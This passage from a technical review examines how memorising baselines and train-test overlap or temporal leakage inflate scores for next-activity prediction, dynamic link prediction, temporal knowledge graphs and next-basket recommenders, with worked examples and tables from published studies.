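One process has five parallel steps, which can occur in 120 different orders, or variants. In a log of 12,000 traces, each variant occurs about 100 times. If the LSTM generates the missing variant 70 times, the score is about 0.7. Even a perfect generator would score about 0.95, because by chance it would sometimes produce the variant fewer than 100 times.

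A whole-prefix lookup table without a fallback would score exactly zero, because it can only continue a prefix in ways that occurred in training and so can only generate training variants. Any score clearly above zero is therefore evidence that a model uses more than stored prefixes.

The LSTMs generalised only partly. Scores were well below 0.80 for processes with parallel steps, and higher for those with loops or a choice between alternatives. The test was mild, because the training data still included all but one of the variants. The researchers had also chosen the network's settings using left-out variants of the process with five parallel steps, which should have favoured the LSTM on that process.

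Those settings mattered a great deal. With little or no protection against overfitting, the networks reproduced the training variants well and the missing one poorly. A longer study, *Can recurrent neural networks learn process model structure?* (Peeperkorn, vanden Broucke and De Weerdt, 2022), found that choosing settings by prediction accuracy alone did not give the best protection against overfitting. A researcher who keeps the most accurate network may therefore discard the one that handles new variants best. Leaving more variants out of training also lowered scores sharply.

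Pfeiffer and colleagues attribute these weaker results to the fact that generating a whole trace is harder than predicting one step. The two tests also use a network's probabilities differently. Suppose that after three of the five parallel steps, the remaining two are equally likely to come next, but one of the resulting routes is missing from training. If the network gives that route's next step a probability of 35% instead of 50%, the missing variant appears only 70% as often as it should. Accuracy would hardly suffer, because it depends only on the network's top guess, and either guess is right half the time. A network can therefore have high accuracy on unseen prefixes and still tend to repeat the training routes.

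### Unseen prefixes in real logs

To test the networks on real cases, Pfeiffer and colleagues used two logs of loan applications, BPI12 and the later BPI17. They trained on the earlier half of the traces and tested on the later half, hoping for many new prefixes. Even so, about 78% of the test prefixes had occurred in training. They then removed these and scored the same networks on the rest. Accuracies are in percent:

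| Log | Model | All test prefixes | Unseen prefixes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPI12 | LSTM | 84.6 | 81.5 |
| BPI12 | MPPN | 83.1 | 72.2 |
| BPI17 | LSTM | 87.2 | 81.2 |
| BPI17 | MPPN | 91.2 | 82.7 |

Both networks lose accuracy on unseen prefixes but remain far better than guessing. The gap between them changes much more. On BPI17, the MPPN leads by 4.0 points on the full test set and by about 1.5 on unseen prefixes. On BPI12, the LSTM's lead grows from 1.4 points to 9.3.

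In BPI12, 78.7% of the test prefixes were seen. The formula for the seen share therefore gives an accuracy on those prefixes of about 85.4% for the LSTM and about 86.1% for the MPPN. The MPPN was slightly better than the LSTM on seen prefixes and much worse on new ones, a difference that isn't visible in the overall scores.

The paper's text and table give different numbers of unseen prefixes. The text gives 29,861 for BPI17, but the table lists that number for BPI12 and 50,530 for BPI17. The table is more likely to be right about BPI12, because that log has about 249,000 prefixes and 21% of half of them would be roughly 27,000. The same calculation for BPI17 gives more than 100,000, which matches neither number.

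As with unfamiliar trips, the drop in accuracy may reflect harder cases as well as memory. A memorising baseline would have helped separate the two, but the researchers did not score one on the unseen prefixes. Results from Bollig, Függer and Nowak suggest it would have done well. On BPI17, their fallback raised the lookup table's accuracy by 17 points. If about a fifth of their test prefixes were new, as seems likely from the other studies, the fallback probably predicted most of those correctly. An accuracy of 81% on unseen prefixes may therefore require little more than counting what followed the last few steps.

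### A last-event count against language models

Weytjens and Weber compared the last-event count with language models from the GPT-2 and Qwen-3 families, which had 39 million to 4 billion parameters. They replaced the models' input and output layers for words with layers for the steps in each log, then fine-tuned the models on that log. They also trained LSTMs and small Transformers from scratch, some with only about 100,000 parameters. They used a chronological split designed to prevent leakage between cases that overlap in time, but such a split does not remove repeated prefixes.

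The fine-tuned models, averaged over all their sizes, clearly beat the count only on BPI12 and BPI17. Neither larger size nor pretraining on ordinary text gave a consistent advantage, and small Transformers trained from scratch often did best. The count took one or two seconds to build, while training a Qwen-3 model took between four minutes and almost five hours.

These results are strong evidence for trying something simpler before using a large language model for this task, at least for models of this size. They don't show that only the last event matters. On most logs, the networks received the steps, the employee or department, and the time since the case began. Only the BPI12 and BPI17 inputs also included an amount of money, so the language models' lead on those two logs may come partly from the extra information.

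It may also come from a longer memory, which doesn't require a neural network. On BPI17, Bollig, Függer and Nowak found that a count with a memory of two events scored 74.2% and one with a memory of four scored 87.0%, so the last-event count is a weak baseline for such a log. To show that the language models learned something beyond counts, researchers would need to compare them with the best n-gram model.

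Weytjens and Weber note that none of the next-activity papers they cite included such a simple baseline. Abb and colleagues had published their lookup table three years earlier, but using one had evidently not become standard practice.

### Why a baseline comes close

A baseline can match a network because the test set repeats the training set, because the highest achievable accuracy is low, because the task is simple, or because the network is poor. These causes need different remedies. A new split can reduce overlap but can't raise the highest achievable accuracy, and a better network won't help if the last event determines the next step.

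Statistics of the log give a first indication. Weytjens and Weber report how many distinct prefixes each log contains, and how uncertain the next step is once the prefix is known. They measure this uncertainty by conditional entropy:

H = −Σ P(x) Σ P(y | x) log₂ P(y | x)

The outer sum is over prefixes x and the inner one over next steps y. H is 0 if each prefix has only one next step, and 1 if each has two equally likely next steps.

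| Log | Prefixes | Distinct prefixes | Share of the ten most common | Conditional entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPI15 | 201,243 | 168,344 | 4.7% | 0.25 |
| BPI17 | 1,100,691 | 246,844 | 14.0% | 0.32 |
| BPI19 | 914,988 | 40,058 | 59.0% | 0.75 |
| BPI20_RFP | 30,153 | 245 | 78.4% | 0.49 |

In BPI20_RFP, 245 distinct prefixes account for more than 30,000 examples, so almost every test prefix will have occurred in training, and the baseline does well, as expected. In BPI15, by contrast, most prefixes are new. All the models did badly on it, even though its low entropy suggests that the next step is easy to predict.

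The entropy is misleading for the same reason as the oracle's ceiling. A prefix that occurs only once has only one recorded next step, so its entropy is zero even if the office could have taken many other steps. The number of distinct prefixes in BPI15 implies that at least 135,445 of its 201,243 examples, or 67%, have a prefix that occurs only once. Researchers could avoid this by calculating entropy and ceilings only for prefixes that occur often, but the results would then describe only the common routes.

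BPI15 also shows that a baseline can do about as well as large models when there is little overlap. It has 324 kinds of step and only 4,411 cases, which is probably too little data for a network to learn what follows each kind. *Let's Simply Count* (Kirchmann, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) found that LSTMs generally struggle with logs like this. The most accurate LSTM tested averaged 65% accuracy over 20 logs, but only 40% on those where more than 90% of traces were unique.

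The choice of network can also make a baseline look better than it is. Kirchmann and colleagues tested a second LSTM that scored only 9% on the logs with mostly unique traces, but reached 38% when they represented each step by counts of the steps around it. Bollig, Függer and colleagues found that a five-event model beat an LSTM by 84.8% to 73.4% on BPI12 when the LSTM could use only the last four events. With the whole prefix, the LSTM scored 85.9%, about one point above the five-event model.

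To tell the explanations apart, a researcher can score the network, the whole-prefix table and the best n-gram model separately on seen and unseen prefixes, and compare all of them with the ceiling:

| Explanation | Pattern in the scores |
|---|---|
| Overlap | The baselines match the network on seen prefixes but fall well behind it on unseen ones |
| Low ceiling | The baselines and the network almost reach the oracle's score, which is far below 100% |
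| Simple task | The n-gram model matches the network on unseen prefixes too, and both are close to the ceiling |
| Poor network | The ceiling is well above both, and a different network or different settings raise the score |

The last pattern needs careful interpretation. When prefixes are rare, the oracle's score is too high, so a network that scores far below it may be unable to close the gap. If no reasonable change to the network helps, the log may contain too little information to predict the next step more accurately.

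More than one explanation can apply. Helpdesk has both almost complete overlap and a ceiling below 80%, and it has too few unseen prefixes to show whether the task is simple. No baseline can settle that question on the existing splits, so a researcher would have to hold out whole variants or use a log with more varied routes.

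## Memorising baselines in networks and repeat purchases

In the office logs, most prefixes in the test set had already appeared in training, even though the test cases came later. Researchers who study changing networks also split their data by date, and there too, predicting from a plain list of past events can match or beat neural networks. A changing network consists of nodes, such as people or airports, and dated interactions between pairs of them, such as emails or flights. The task is to predict whether a given pair will interact at a given later time.

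Poursafaei, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Evaluation for Dynamic Link Prediction*, tested five neural networks on 13 such data sets. They trained on the earliest 70% of each, tuned on the next 15% and tested on the last 15%. Their memorising baseline, EdgeBank, keeps a list of the pairs that have interacted. It predicts an interaction for every pair on the list and for no others. One variant never removes a pair, while the other keeps only pairs from a recent time window the same length as the test period.

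Two indices describe how much a network repeats itself:

recurrence index = pairs that occur in both periods ÷ pairs in the training period

surprise index = pairs that occur only in the test period ÷ pairs in the test period

Suppose four pairs of people in an office of 100 exchange emails during the training period: Ana–Ben, Ana–Cem, Ben–Dora and Cem–Dora. In the test period the pairs are Ana–Ben, Ben–Dora and Ana–Dora. Two of the four training pairs return, so the recurrence index is 50%. One of the three test pairs is new, so the surprise index is 33%. EdgeBank with unlimited memory correctly predicts the other two test pairs.

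Part of the repetition comes from the way a network was recorded. One of the 13 data sets contains 157,474 edits to Wikipedia pages but only 18,257 different pairs of editor and page, or almost nine edits per pair. *Towards Ideal Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (2024) attributes much of this repetition to automatic saving, which stores one editing session as several edits to the same page.

### Wrong answers that were too easy

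A program that always answers yes would get a perfect score on a test made only of true pairs. Half of the test therefore consists of pairs that did not interact at the time being tested. Researchers usually made these by replacing one node of a true pair with a random node.

Most networks are sparse, so two random nodes have almost certainly never met. The Wikipedia data have 9,227 nodes and 42.6 million possible pairs, of which about one in 2,300 ever interacted. EdgeBank rejects nearly all such wrong answers without any knowledge of when a pair will be active. For a predictor that answers only yes or no,

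AUC = ½ × (share of true pairs accepted + share of wrong pairs rejected)

In the office example, EdgeBank accepts two of the three true pairs. If it rejects every random pair, its AUC is ½ × (2/3 + 1) = 0.83. Suppose the wrong answers are instead Ana–Cem and Cem–Dora, two pairs that used to write to each other but no longer do. Both are on the list, so EdgeBank accepts them and its AUC falls to ½ × (2/3 + 0) = 0.33. The variant with a time window would still score 0.83 if those two pairs had stopped writing before the window began.

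Poursafaei and colleagues repeated their tests with wrong answers of this kind, which they call historical: pairs from the training period that are inactive at the moment in question. In a third test, the wrong answers were inactive pairs that had first appeared during the test period. Averaging the published scores over the 13 networks gives these AUCs:

| Method | Random wrong answers | Inactive pairs from training | Inactive pairs first seen in the test |
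|---|---|---|---|
| CAWN | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| TGN | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| JODIE | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| EdgeBank, time window | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| DyRep | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| EdgeBank, unlimited | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| TGAT | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

(For TGN on the flight network, the average uses 0.98, which follows from the paper's table of losses, and not the 0.80 printed among the scores.)

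The neural network CAWN led comfortably when the wrong answers were random pairs. It dropped to fourth place when they were pairs that had interacted in training but were inactive at test time, and EdgeBank with a time window rose to second, just behind TGN. On a network of users and songs, CAWN's AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.40, which means it rated the inactive pairs above the active ones more often than not. CAWN had evidently learned that familiar pairs tend to interact, but much less about when they do.

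Poursafaei and colleagues also compared each network's predictions with those of EdgeBank with unlimited memory. CAWN's predictions were the most similar, and its score fell the most under the harder tests. JODIE ranked second on both measures. This suggests that part of the networks' scores came from memorisation, but five models are too few to establish this firmly.

Random wrong answers are easy to reject only when the network is sparse. In a data set of United Nations votes, about 78% of possible ordered pairs of countries had voted alike at some time. A random pair was usually already on EdgeBank's list, so the unlimited version scored only 0.58. The time-window version scored 0.62 against random pairs and 0.79 against inactive ones, because countries that no longer voted alike had often dropped out of the window.

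### Surprise and rank

Later benchmarks replace the yes-or-no question with a ranking. Given one node and a time, the model ranks the true partner among many wrong candidates. The usual score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR):

MRR = (1 ÷ N) × the sum over all N questions of 1 ÷ (rank of the true answer)

If the true answer ranks first, second and tenth across three questions, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) ÷ 3 = 0.53. A perfect model scores 1.

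In *Base3*, Kondrup (2025) used this score on the Wikipedia edits and four larger networks. Her baseline, also called Base3, needs no training. It combines EdgeBank with the recent popularity of each node and a record of which nodes occur together. On the three networks with a surprise index of 12% or less, Base3 scored between 0.74 and 0.79. It beat all four neural networks on one of these and came within 0.06 of the best on the other two. On the network with a surprise index of 82%, Base3 scored 0.45 and the best neural network scored 0.77. On the network with an index of 99%, Base3 scored 0.11 and the best neural network scored 0.52.

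The ranking of the neural networks also changed between datasets. GraphMixer had the lowest score of the four on the Wikipedia edits (0.12) and the highest on the network with 99% surprise (0.52). A researcher who had only the Wikipedia data would have discarded the model that did best on new pairs.

### What learning adds to memory

Pollard (2026), in *EdgeReMIND*, measured memory and learning separately on the eight data sets of TGB 2.0, a benchmark in which nodes can have several kinds of relation. EdgeReMIND gives each candidate 15 numbers. They describe how often and how recently the candidate occurred with the same partner and relation, with the same relation, or at all. The score is a weighted sum of these numbers. Before training, Pollard set the weights by hand, mostly on exact repeats. Training then adjusts the 15 weights separately for each relation. The difference between the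 two scores is what learning adds:

| Data set | EdgeBank, unlimited | EdgeReMIND, untrained | EdgeReMIND, trained | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thgl-myket | 0.456 | 0.902 | 0.905 | +0.003 |
| thgl-github | 0.413 | 0.439 | 0.784 | +0.344 |
| thgl-software | 0.449 | 0.179 | 0.500 | +0.322 |
| thgl-forum | 0.617 | 0.643 | 0.732 | +0.089 |
| tkgl-smallpedia | 0.333 | 0.425 | 0.613 | +0.188 |
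| tkgl-wikidata | 0.535 | 0.575 | 0.631 | +0.056 |
| tkgl-icews | 0.009 | 0.269 | 0.270 | +0.001 |
| tkgl-polecat | 0.045 | 0.180 | 0.170 | −0.010 |

On thgl-myket, data from an app store, memory accounts for 0.902 of the final score of 0.905. This memory covers frequency, recency and popularity in addition to what EdgeBank's memory covers, and EdgeBank reaches half that score. On thgl-github, in contrast, training adds 0.344.

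The gain from training depends on how good the hand-set weights were. On thgl-software they did much worse than EdgeBank, so most of the 0.322 gain only closes that gap, and the trained model beats EdgeBank by just 0.05. The gain on thgl-github is more convincing because the untrained model was already slightly better than EdgeBank.

A small gain from training shows only that adjusting 15 weights per relation helped little, and there may still have been more to learn. Pollard writes that simple memorisation "nearly solves" thgl-myket and tkgl-icews, but an MRR of 0.27 on tkgl-icews is far from a solution. On thgl-software, a neural network called STHN scored 0.731, so there was more to learn than EdgeReMIND could represent. Even a large gain doesn't show that the model can handle new patterns, because all 15 inputs are records of the past and training only changes how the model weighs them.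 Pollard acknowledges that it cannot generalise to novel patterns.

EdgeReMIND has the highest reported score on six of the eight data sets. These include the three largest, on which the neural networks on the benchmark's leaderboard exceeded the benchmark's limits on memory or time. Ranking first on those three is a practical advantage, but it doesn't show that memorisation predicts better than a neural network with enough computing power would.

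### Facts that remain true

A temporal knowledge graph stores dated facts, such as that the footballer Marta played for the club Umeå IK in 2005. The task is to fill in the missing part of a later fact, for instance the club she will play for in 2010. Gastinger, Meilicke and colleagues (2024), in *History Repeats Itself*, built a baseline that assumes past facts will recur. Leaving out a constant that does not affect the ranking, its score for a candidate is

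score = the sum of 2^(−λ × age) over all past times at which the fact held

The number λ sets how fast old facts lose weight. With λ = 0 the baseline counts occurrences, and with λ = 1 or more the candidate from the most recent fact always ranks first. Bayern Munich won five of the nine German championships from 2001 to 2009, but Wolfsburg won the last one. For 2010, Bayern leads by 5 to 1 with λ = 0, while Wolfsburg leads by 0.50 to 0.35 with λ = 1. Gastinger and colleagues chose λ for each relation on validation data, because counting suits championships while players' contracts call for recency. If a fact has never occurred, the baseline scores the candidate by how common it is in that relation.

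They compared it with 11 published methods on five data sets, all split by time:

| Data set | Test facts that had held before | Baseline MRR | Best other MRR | Baseline's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO | 92.7% | 0.909 | 0.892 | first |
| WIKI | 87.0% | 0.815 | 0.823 | third |
| GDELT | 64.9% | 0.245 | 0.217 | first |
| ICEWS14 | 52.4% | 0.372 | 0.474 | ninth |
| ICEWS18 | 50.4% | 0.287 | 0.337 | tenth |

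YAGO records facts by year, so a player who stays at a club for four years produces four facts. All of the 92.7% had also held the year before, so copying last year's answer is almost unbeatable. A later test period would contain just as many continuing contracts. On the two ICEWS data sets, where about half the facts were new, most of the published methods beat the baseline.

On YAGO, one method proposed a football stadium as a player, and another predicted that people were married to themselves. However, such mistakes explain little of the gap. Gastinger and colleagues counted the questions where last year's answer was right but a method proposed a fact that had never occurred. The worst of the four methods examined did this 525 times in about 40,000 questions.

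### Repeat purchases

Shopping data allow a more direct comparison, because each item in a basket is either one the customer has bought before or a new one. Li, Jullien and colleagues (2021), in *A Next Basket Recommendation Reality Check*, tested seven published methods on three collections of shop purchases. Their strongest simple baseline recommends the items the customer has bought most often and fills any empty places with the shop's most popular items. The table gives recall, the share of the items in the customer's actual next basket that were among ten recommendations, in percent:

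| Data set | Repeat items in the actual baskets | Frequency baseline | Best nearest-neighbour method | DNNTSP | Four other neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaFeng | 18.8 | 12.1 | 12.5 | 15.3 | 11.3–13.5 |
| Dunnhumby | 40.9 | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.0 | 9.5–16.9 |
| Instacart | 59.7 | 32.7 | 36.0 | 33.3 | 7.1–21.3 |

On Dunnhumby and Instacart, the baseline beat four of the five neural networks by a wide margin, and the fifth, DNNTSP, beat the baseline by only about 2% in relative terms. Earlier papers missed this because they compared three of the five networks only with a list of the shop's most popular items, which ignores the customer's own history.

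Scoring repeat and new items separately explains the result. On Instacart, DNNTSP found 54.8% of the repeat items and 0.2% of the new ones. Another network, Dream, found 10.1% and 3.7%. Dream was better at finding new items, which is harder, but it scored lower overall because a place in the predicted basket is more likely to be correct when it goes to a repeat item. *Information Discovery in e-Commerce* gives a reason why new items are harder to find. A customer's repeat items usually number in the low hundreds, while a grocery catalogue may contain more than 50,000 items.

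The average also hides the results for customers who rarely buy the same items again. On Dunnhumby, 31% of customers had baskets in which at most a fifth of the items were repeat purchases, and these customers contributed only 5% of DNNTSP's total recall. A shop could improve its average score while serving them worse.

Li and colleagues put each customer entirely in either the training set or the test set. Splitting by person exposed the leak in the EEG studies, but it makes no difference to the frequency baseline, which learns nothing from other customers' personal habits. The baseline uses the test customer's earlier baskets, which a shop would legitimately have when making the recommendation.

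The later paper *T-REX* (2026), which predicts grocery categories, uses a customer's most frequent purchases as its main baseline. *Time-Interval-Aware Disentangled Expert Modeling for Next-Basket Recommendation* (2026) finds consistently lower repeat rates for beauty, sports and home products than for groceries. The frequency baseline would be weak for those products, so beating it there would be little evidence that a model can predict repeats.

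### Harder wrong answers and separate scores

A stricter split helps when a random one would hide new kinds of input. *Try with Simpler* (2023) tests ways to detect faults in system logs, the messages that computers record as they run. It avoids shuffling the sequences before splitting them, because shuffling could leak information and hide the problem of messages that never occurred in training. The order of messages may matter little for detecting faults. *What Information Contributes to Log-based Anomaly Detection?* (2024) cites earlier studies in which simple models could outperform complex ones and most anomalies had no direct connection with the sequence of events.

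In networks and shopping baskets, much of the repetition is part of the behaviour being predicted, so it remains after a split by date. Removing it would make the test less like actual use, as has been argued for overlap in office logs. Researchers can instead change the test's wrong answers, which should match the decision the prediction serves. In Poursafaei and colleagues' example of air traffic, it is useful to predict that a regular commuter flight will be cancelled, but not that no flight will connect the North and South Poles this week. A test of cancellation predictions therefore needs wrong answers that include regular flights that did not run.

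The same choice would be wrong for data in which pairs rarely repeat. Yi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *TGB-Seq Benchmark*, collected eight such networks, including film ratings and patent citations. If nobody rates a film twice, a program could easily reject any film the user has already rated. Yi and colleagues therefore returned to random wrong answers, 100 for each true one. EdgeBank gains nothing from them here because the true answers are not on its list either.

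Yi and colleagues also scored repeated and new pairs separately on four older networks, and found that the scores differed by up to eightfold. The gap is this large partly because the wrong answers are chosen at random. A repeated pair is often the only familiar one among 101 candidates, so a model can rank it first from memory alone. Scoring the two groups separately and using harder wrong answers would show whether a model can also predict which familiar pair will be active next. *MambaTG* (2026) adopts part of this approach. It uses separate tables to report results for data sets dominated by repeated pairs and those dominated by new pairs, and includes EdgeBank among its baselines.

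Simple counts can still score well on a test without repeats. Yi and colleagues built an artificial data set in which one group of users always chooses items 0 to 4 in order and another always chooses items 5 to 9. After a user's first four choices, the model had to predict whether item 4 or item 9 came next. Nine methods for networks that change over time, including EdgeBank, scored about 50% to 53% in average precision, where guessing gives 50%. A network designed for recommendation scored 100%. The task was hard for the nine methods partly because both groups acted at exactly the same times and the items had no features to distinguish them. The last-event count from the office logs would also have scored 100%, since item 4 always follows item 3. EdgeBank alone is therefore too weak a baseline for such data, and researchers should add one that counts which item follows which.

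## Splitting by time

Researchers who study changing networks usually split their data at a single date, but recommendation researchers often don't. To test how well a model predicts a user's next item, they usually use a leave-one-out split, which holds out each user's last event for testing and uses that user's earlier events for training. This preserves the order of events within each user's history but not between users. Because a recommender learns from all users together, it can train on other users' events that happened after the event it is tested on.

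### Three customers on one calendar

Suppose an online bookshop has three customers, who buy the following books in one year. A leave-one-out split divides their purchases like this:

| Customer | Training purchases | Test purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Ida | P on 10 January, Q on 5 February | R on 12 March |
| Jon | P on 20 February, Q on 15 April, R on 2 May | S on 9 September |
| Kim | Q on 11 June, R on 20 June, S on 8 August | T on 30 October |

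The test purchase comes last in each row, but the training set can still include later purchases by other customers. For example, the last-event count predicts Ida's 12 March purchase from her latest book, Q. Two customers in the training set bought another book after Q, and both chose R, so the count correctly predicts R. Both bought R after 12 March, Jon in May and Kim in June. On 12 March the shop's records held only three purchases, Ida's P and Q and Jon's P, and nobody could have inferred R from those.

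Neural recommenders can use the same information. Many use collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar histories have chosen. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation*, point out that users can be connected indirectly. If users A and B chose some of the same items, and B and C chose others in common, a model may treat A and C as similar even if everything C chose appeared after A had left.

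Later purchases can also lower a score. Suppose S came out in July, and Jon and Kim both bought it directly after Q. The count would then recommend S to Ida in March, four months before she could buy it, so the recommendation would be wrong.

A single cut-off date prevents both effects. With a cut-off on 1 September, the training set contains the nine purchases before that date, and the test set contains Jon's S and Kim's T. The count can still predict Jon's purchase correctly, because Kim bought S after R in August, before the cut-off.

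However, splitting by date has two drawbacks. Ida drops out of the test because she bought nothing after August. Nobody bought T before the cut-off, so a model that knows only the books in its training set can't recommend it to Kim.

### One date, a date per user or repeated dates

Some researchers give each user a separate cutoff date instead of using one date for everyone, for example by testing on the last 20% of each user's events. Luca and colleagues describe a split of this kind for their mobility data. It leaks in the same way as leave-one-out, because one user's training events can come after another user's test events. Holding out whole users still leaks if the training users' events come after the test events. *HORIZON* (2026), a benchmark for predicting user behaviour, combines held-out users with a fixed date, so it can also test models on users who are not in the training data.

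A third option is to repeat the split at several dates. *RecNextEval* (2026), a program for testing recommenders, gives the example of a model trained on data from January and February. The researcher tests it on March, adds March to the training data, and then tests it on April. The most detailed version, called prequential evaluation, tests the model on each event before adding that event to the training data.

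Large windows can reintroduce leakage. *Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint* (Sun, 2023) describes a version of this split in which a model may also learn from the other events in the window it is being tested on. Shorter windows reduce the leakage, and training only on earlier windows removes it.

Few published studies have split all users' data at the same date. Ji and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 85 papers from 2017 to 2019, in which 53.7% used a random split, 28% used leave-one-out and 12.3% split at a point in time. Sun found that 59% of 88 papers from one conference between 2020 and 2022 used random or leave-one-out splits. Leave-one-out is more common in work on models that predict the next item from a sequence. *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) found it in 77.3% of 75 such papers from 2022 to 2024.

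### Adding future data in controlled amounts

Ji and colleagues measured how later events affect a score by keeping the test events fixed and changing only the training set. They used ten years of data from each of four datasets: film ratings from MovieLens, business reviews from Yelp, and Amazon reviews of music and electronics. The test users were those whose last event fell in the fifth year. The first training set ended with that year, and each later one added another year, up to the tenth.

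They tuned and trained four common recommenders on each training set. BPR and NeuMF describe each user and item by a list of numbers, LightGCN uses the network of links between users and items, and SASRec uses the order of a user's events. The score was the hit rate, which is the share of test events for which the true item was among 20 recommendations. The table gives the lowest and highest change relative to the first training set, in percent:

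| Data set | BPR | NeuMF | LightGCN | SASRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | −8.0 to +2.3 | −4.1 to +0.9 | −3.8 to +11.1 | −5.3 to +17.2 |
| Yelp | −17.8 to +9.2 | −6.1 to +18.3 | −0.3 to +10.8 | −13.6 to +1.9 |
| Amazon music | +19.3 to +37.2 | +39.6 to +65.6 | 0 to +22.8 | −5.4 to +3.3 |
| Amazon electronics | +6.4 to +22.9 | −38.1 to +14.3 | −9.7 to +22.4 | −7.5 to +62.5 |

Most models scored higher with some amounts of future data and lower with others. Their ranking also changed. On the electronics data, SASRec rose from last place to second when the researchers added all the later years. Subtracting a fixed amount from a leaky score therefore can't correct it.

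One reason for the losses is that a model trained on later events can recommend items that were not yet available. With all ten years in training, 5,205 of NeuMF's 61,860 recommendations to the Yelp test users, or about 8%, were businesses that nobody had reviewed by the time of the test event. Ji and colleagues treat an item as available from its first review, so these recommendations could not be right. Later events can also bias a model towards tastes that did not exist at the time.

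The gains may come from later events that show which items go together, as in Ida's case, and also from the larger amount of data. The music training set grew from 18,283 events to 114,004, and BPR and NeuMF gained at every step. Extra data from earlier years might also have helped them. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding later years, but it doesn't separate the benefit of training on future events from that of having more examples.

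Some of the swings may also be noise, although each figure is an average of three runs. The electronics test had only 652 events, so a hit rate of 5% means about 33 hits, and ten more or fewer would change the score by 30%. The starting point also had leakage, because the first training set included events from later in the fifth year than some of the test events.

### Do different splits rank models differently?

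A biased score matters less if the bias is equal for every model, because the ranking stays the same. In *Exploring Data Splitting Strategies for the Evaluation of Recommendation Models*, Meng, McCreadie and colleagues (2020) tested seven recommenders on two grocery datasets, Tafeng and Dunnhumby, to see whether the ranking changed with the split. They held out each customer's last item, each customer's last basket, or all purchases after a single date applied to every customer.

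The comparison used NDCG, a score that gives more credit the higher the true items appear in a list of recommendations. A single true item earns 1 point in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.29 in tenth. On the Tafeng dataset, the Triple2Vec model ranked first when the test set held each customer's last item and third when the data was split by date.

Seven models are too few to rule out chance, so Meng and colleagues also trained 230 versions of three models and compared the rankings by Kendall's τ:

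τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A τ of 1 means that two splits rank all the models in the same order. Here, τ ranged from 0.53 to 0.76. If there are no ties, the share of model pairs that two splits rank in opposite order is (1 − τ) ÷ 2, or 12% to 24% here.

Leakage is only one possible cause of this disagreement. Meng and colleagues also filtered customers more strictly for the split by date, which left 1,997 customers in Tafeng compared with 9,238 for the other two splits. The stricter filter alone would have moved up a model that suits frequent shoppers. They still recommend splitting at a global date by default because it is the most realistic option, and they ask researchers to publish the exact split.

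### Which event to predict after the cut-off

Researchers who split by a cut-off date must still choose which of a user's later events the model should predict. Gusak and colleagues compared these choices on eight data sets: Amazon reviews of beauty and sports products, beer reviews, two sizes of MovieLens, clicks in two online shops, and music plays from the streaming service Zvuk. They set the cut-off after the first 90% of all events and trained three neural networks in about a hundred settings each.

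As a reference, they predicted every event after the cut-off in turn, using all of the user's earlier events as input, and then averaged the scores by user. The input may include events after the cut-off, because a shop would know a customer's purchase on Monday when recommending something on Tuesday. The model itself stays as it was at the cut-off. The table shows how well other tests agreed with this reference, using NDCG for ten recommendations and averaging over the data sets. The last column follows from τ if there are no ties:

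| What the model has to predict | Kendall's τ | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| One random event per user after the cut-off | 0.91 | 4.5% |
| Each user's last event after the cut-off | 0.83 | 8.5% |
| Each user's last event, with no cut-off (leave-one-out) | 0.71 | 14.5% |
| Each user's first event after the cut-off | 0.62 | 19% |
| All of a user's events after the cut-off, as one set | 0.43 | 28.5% |

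Two of the cut-off tests agreed with the reference less well than leave-one-out did. The first event after the cut-off is unusual because the cut-off often falls between two visits. On Zvuk, the median gap before that event was four days, compared with 14 seconds between events in general. Predicting all later events as one set is a different task, since a song the user plays next week counts as much as the next song.

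The high agreement for a random event is almost guaranteed, because that event is drawn from the same events as the reference. The researchers also chose the reference by judging what is realistic, without using results from a live shop. When they compared only the best version of each model, leave-one-out did better and ranked the models in nearly the same order as the reference. It seems less reliable for choosing between many similar versions of a model, as researchers do when tuning.

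Tuning needs a validation set, which can leak too. Gusak and colleagues compared three ways to choose one: a second, earlier cut-off; each user's last event before the test cut-off; and the complete histories of randomly chosen users. Validation scores agreed with test scores about equally well for all three, with τ between 0.80 and 0.83. The second cut-off gave slightly better agreement, but it keeps the most recent data out of training. On the beauty products, retraining the network SASRec+ with the validation data included raised its test score from 0.022 to 0.040.

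They therefore recommend splitting all users' data at one date and testing on each user's last event after it, a random one, or every one in turn. They also recommend validating the same way with an earlier date, then retraining the model before the final test. The best date depends on the data. A cut-off at 90% of events gave Zvuk an eight-day test period with about 8,400 users. The same cut-off gave the smaller MovieLens set about 1,200 users and a test period of 790 days, longer than most shops would leave a model unchanged.

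### Traces that cross the cut-off

Unlike a purchase, an office case can take months, so some cases are still open at the cut-off. *Towards Reproducibility in Predictive Process Mining* (Stritzel, Hühnerbein et al., 2025) calls the treatment of these cases an open question. The usual public logs have no official split, so each research group has had to decide for itself how to treat them.

Weytjens and De Weerdt (2021), in *Creating Unbiased Public Benchmark Datasets with Data Leakage Prevention*, propose a procedure that deals with the cut-off and the end of the log together:

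1. Set a maximum duration and remove the cases that took longer, up to 5% of the log.
2. Subtract the maximum duration from the date on which the log ends. This gives the latest start date. Remove all cases that began after it.
3. Choose a cut-off date and train only on cases that had finished by then.
4. Use the remaining cases for testing, but score only predictions made between the cut-off and the latest start date.

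Suppose the loan office's log ends on 31 December and the maximum duration is 60 days. The latest start date is then 1 November. With a cut-off on 1 September, the procedure treats four cases as follows:

| Case | Steps | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A on 3 May, B on 10 May, C on 17 May, D on 24 May | Training |
| 2 | A on 20 August, B on 28 August, C on 8 September, D on 15 September | Test, only the prediction after ABC |
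| 3 | A on 5 October, B on 12 October, C on 19 October, D on 26 October | Test, all three predictions |
| 4 | A on 20 November, B on 24 November, D on 1 December | Removed |

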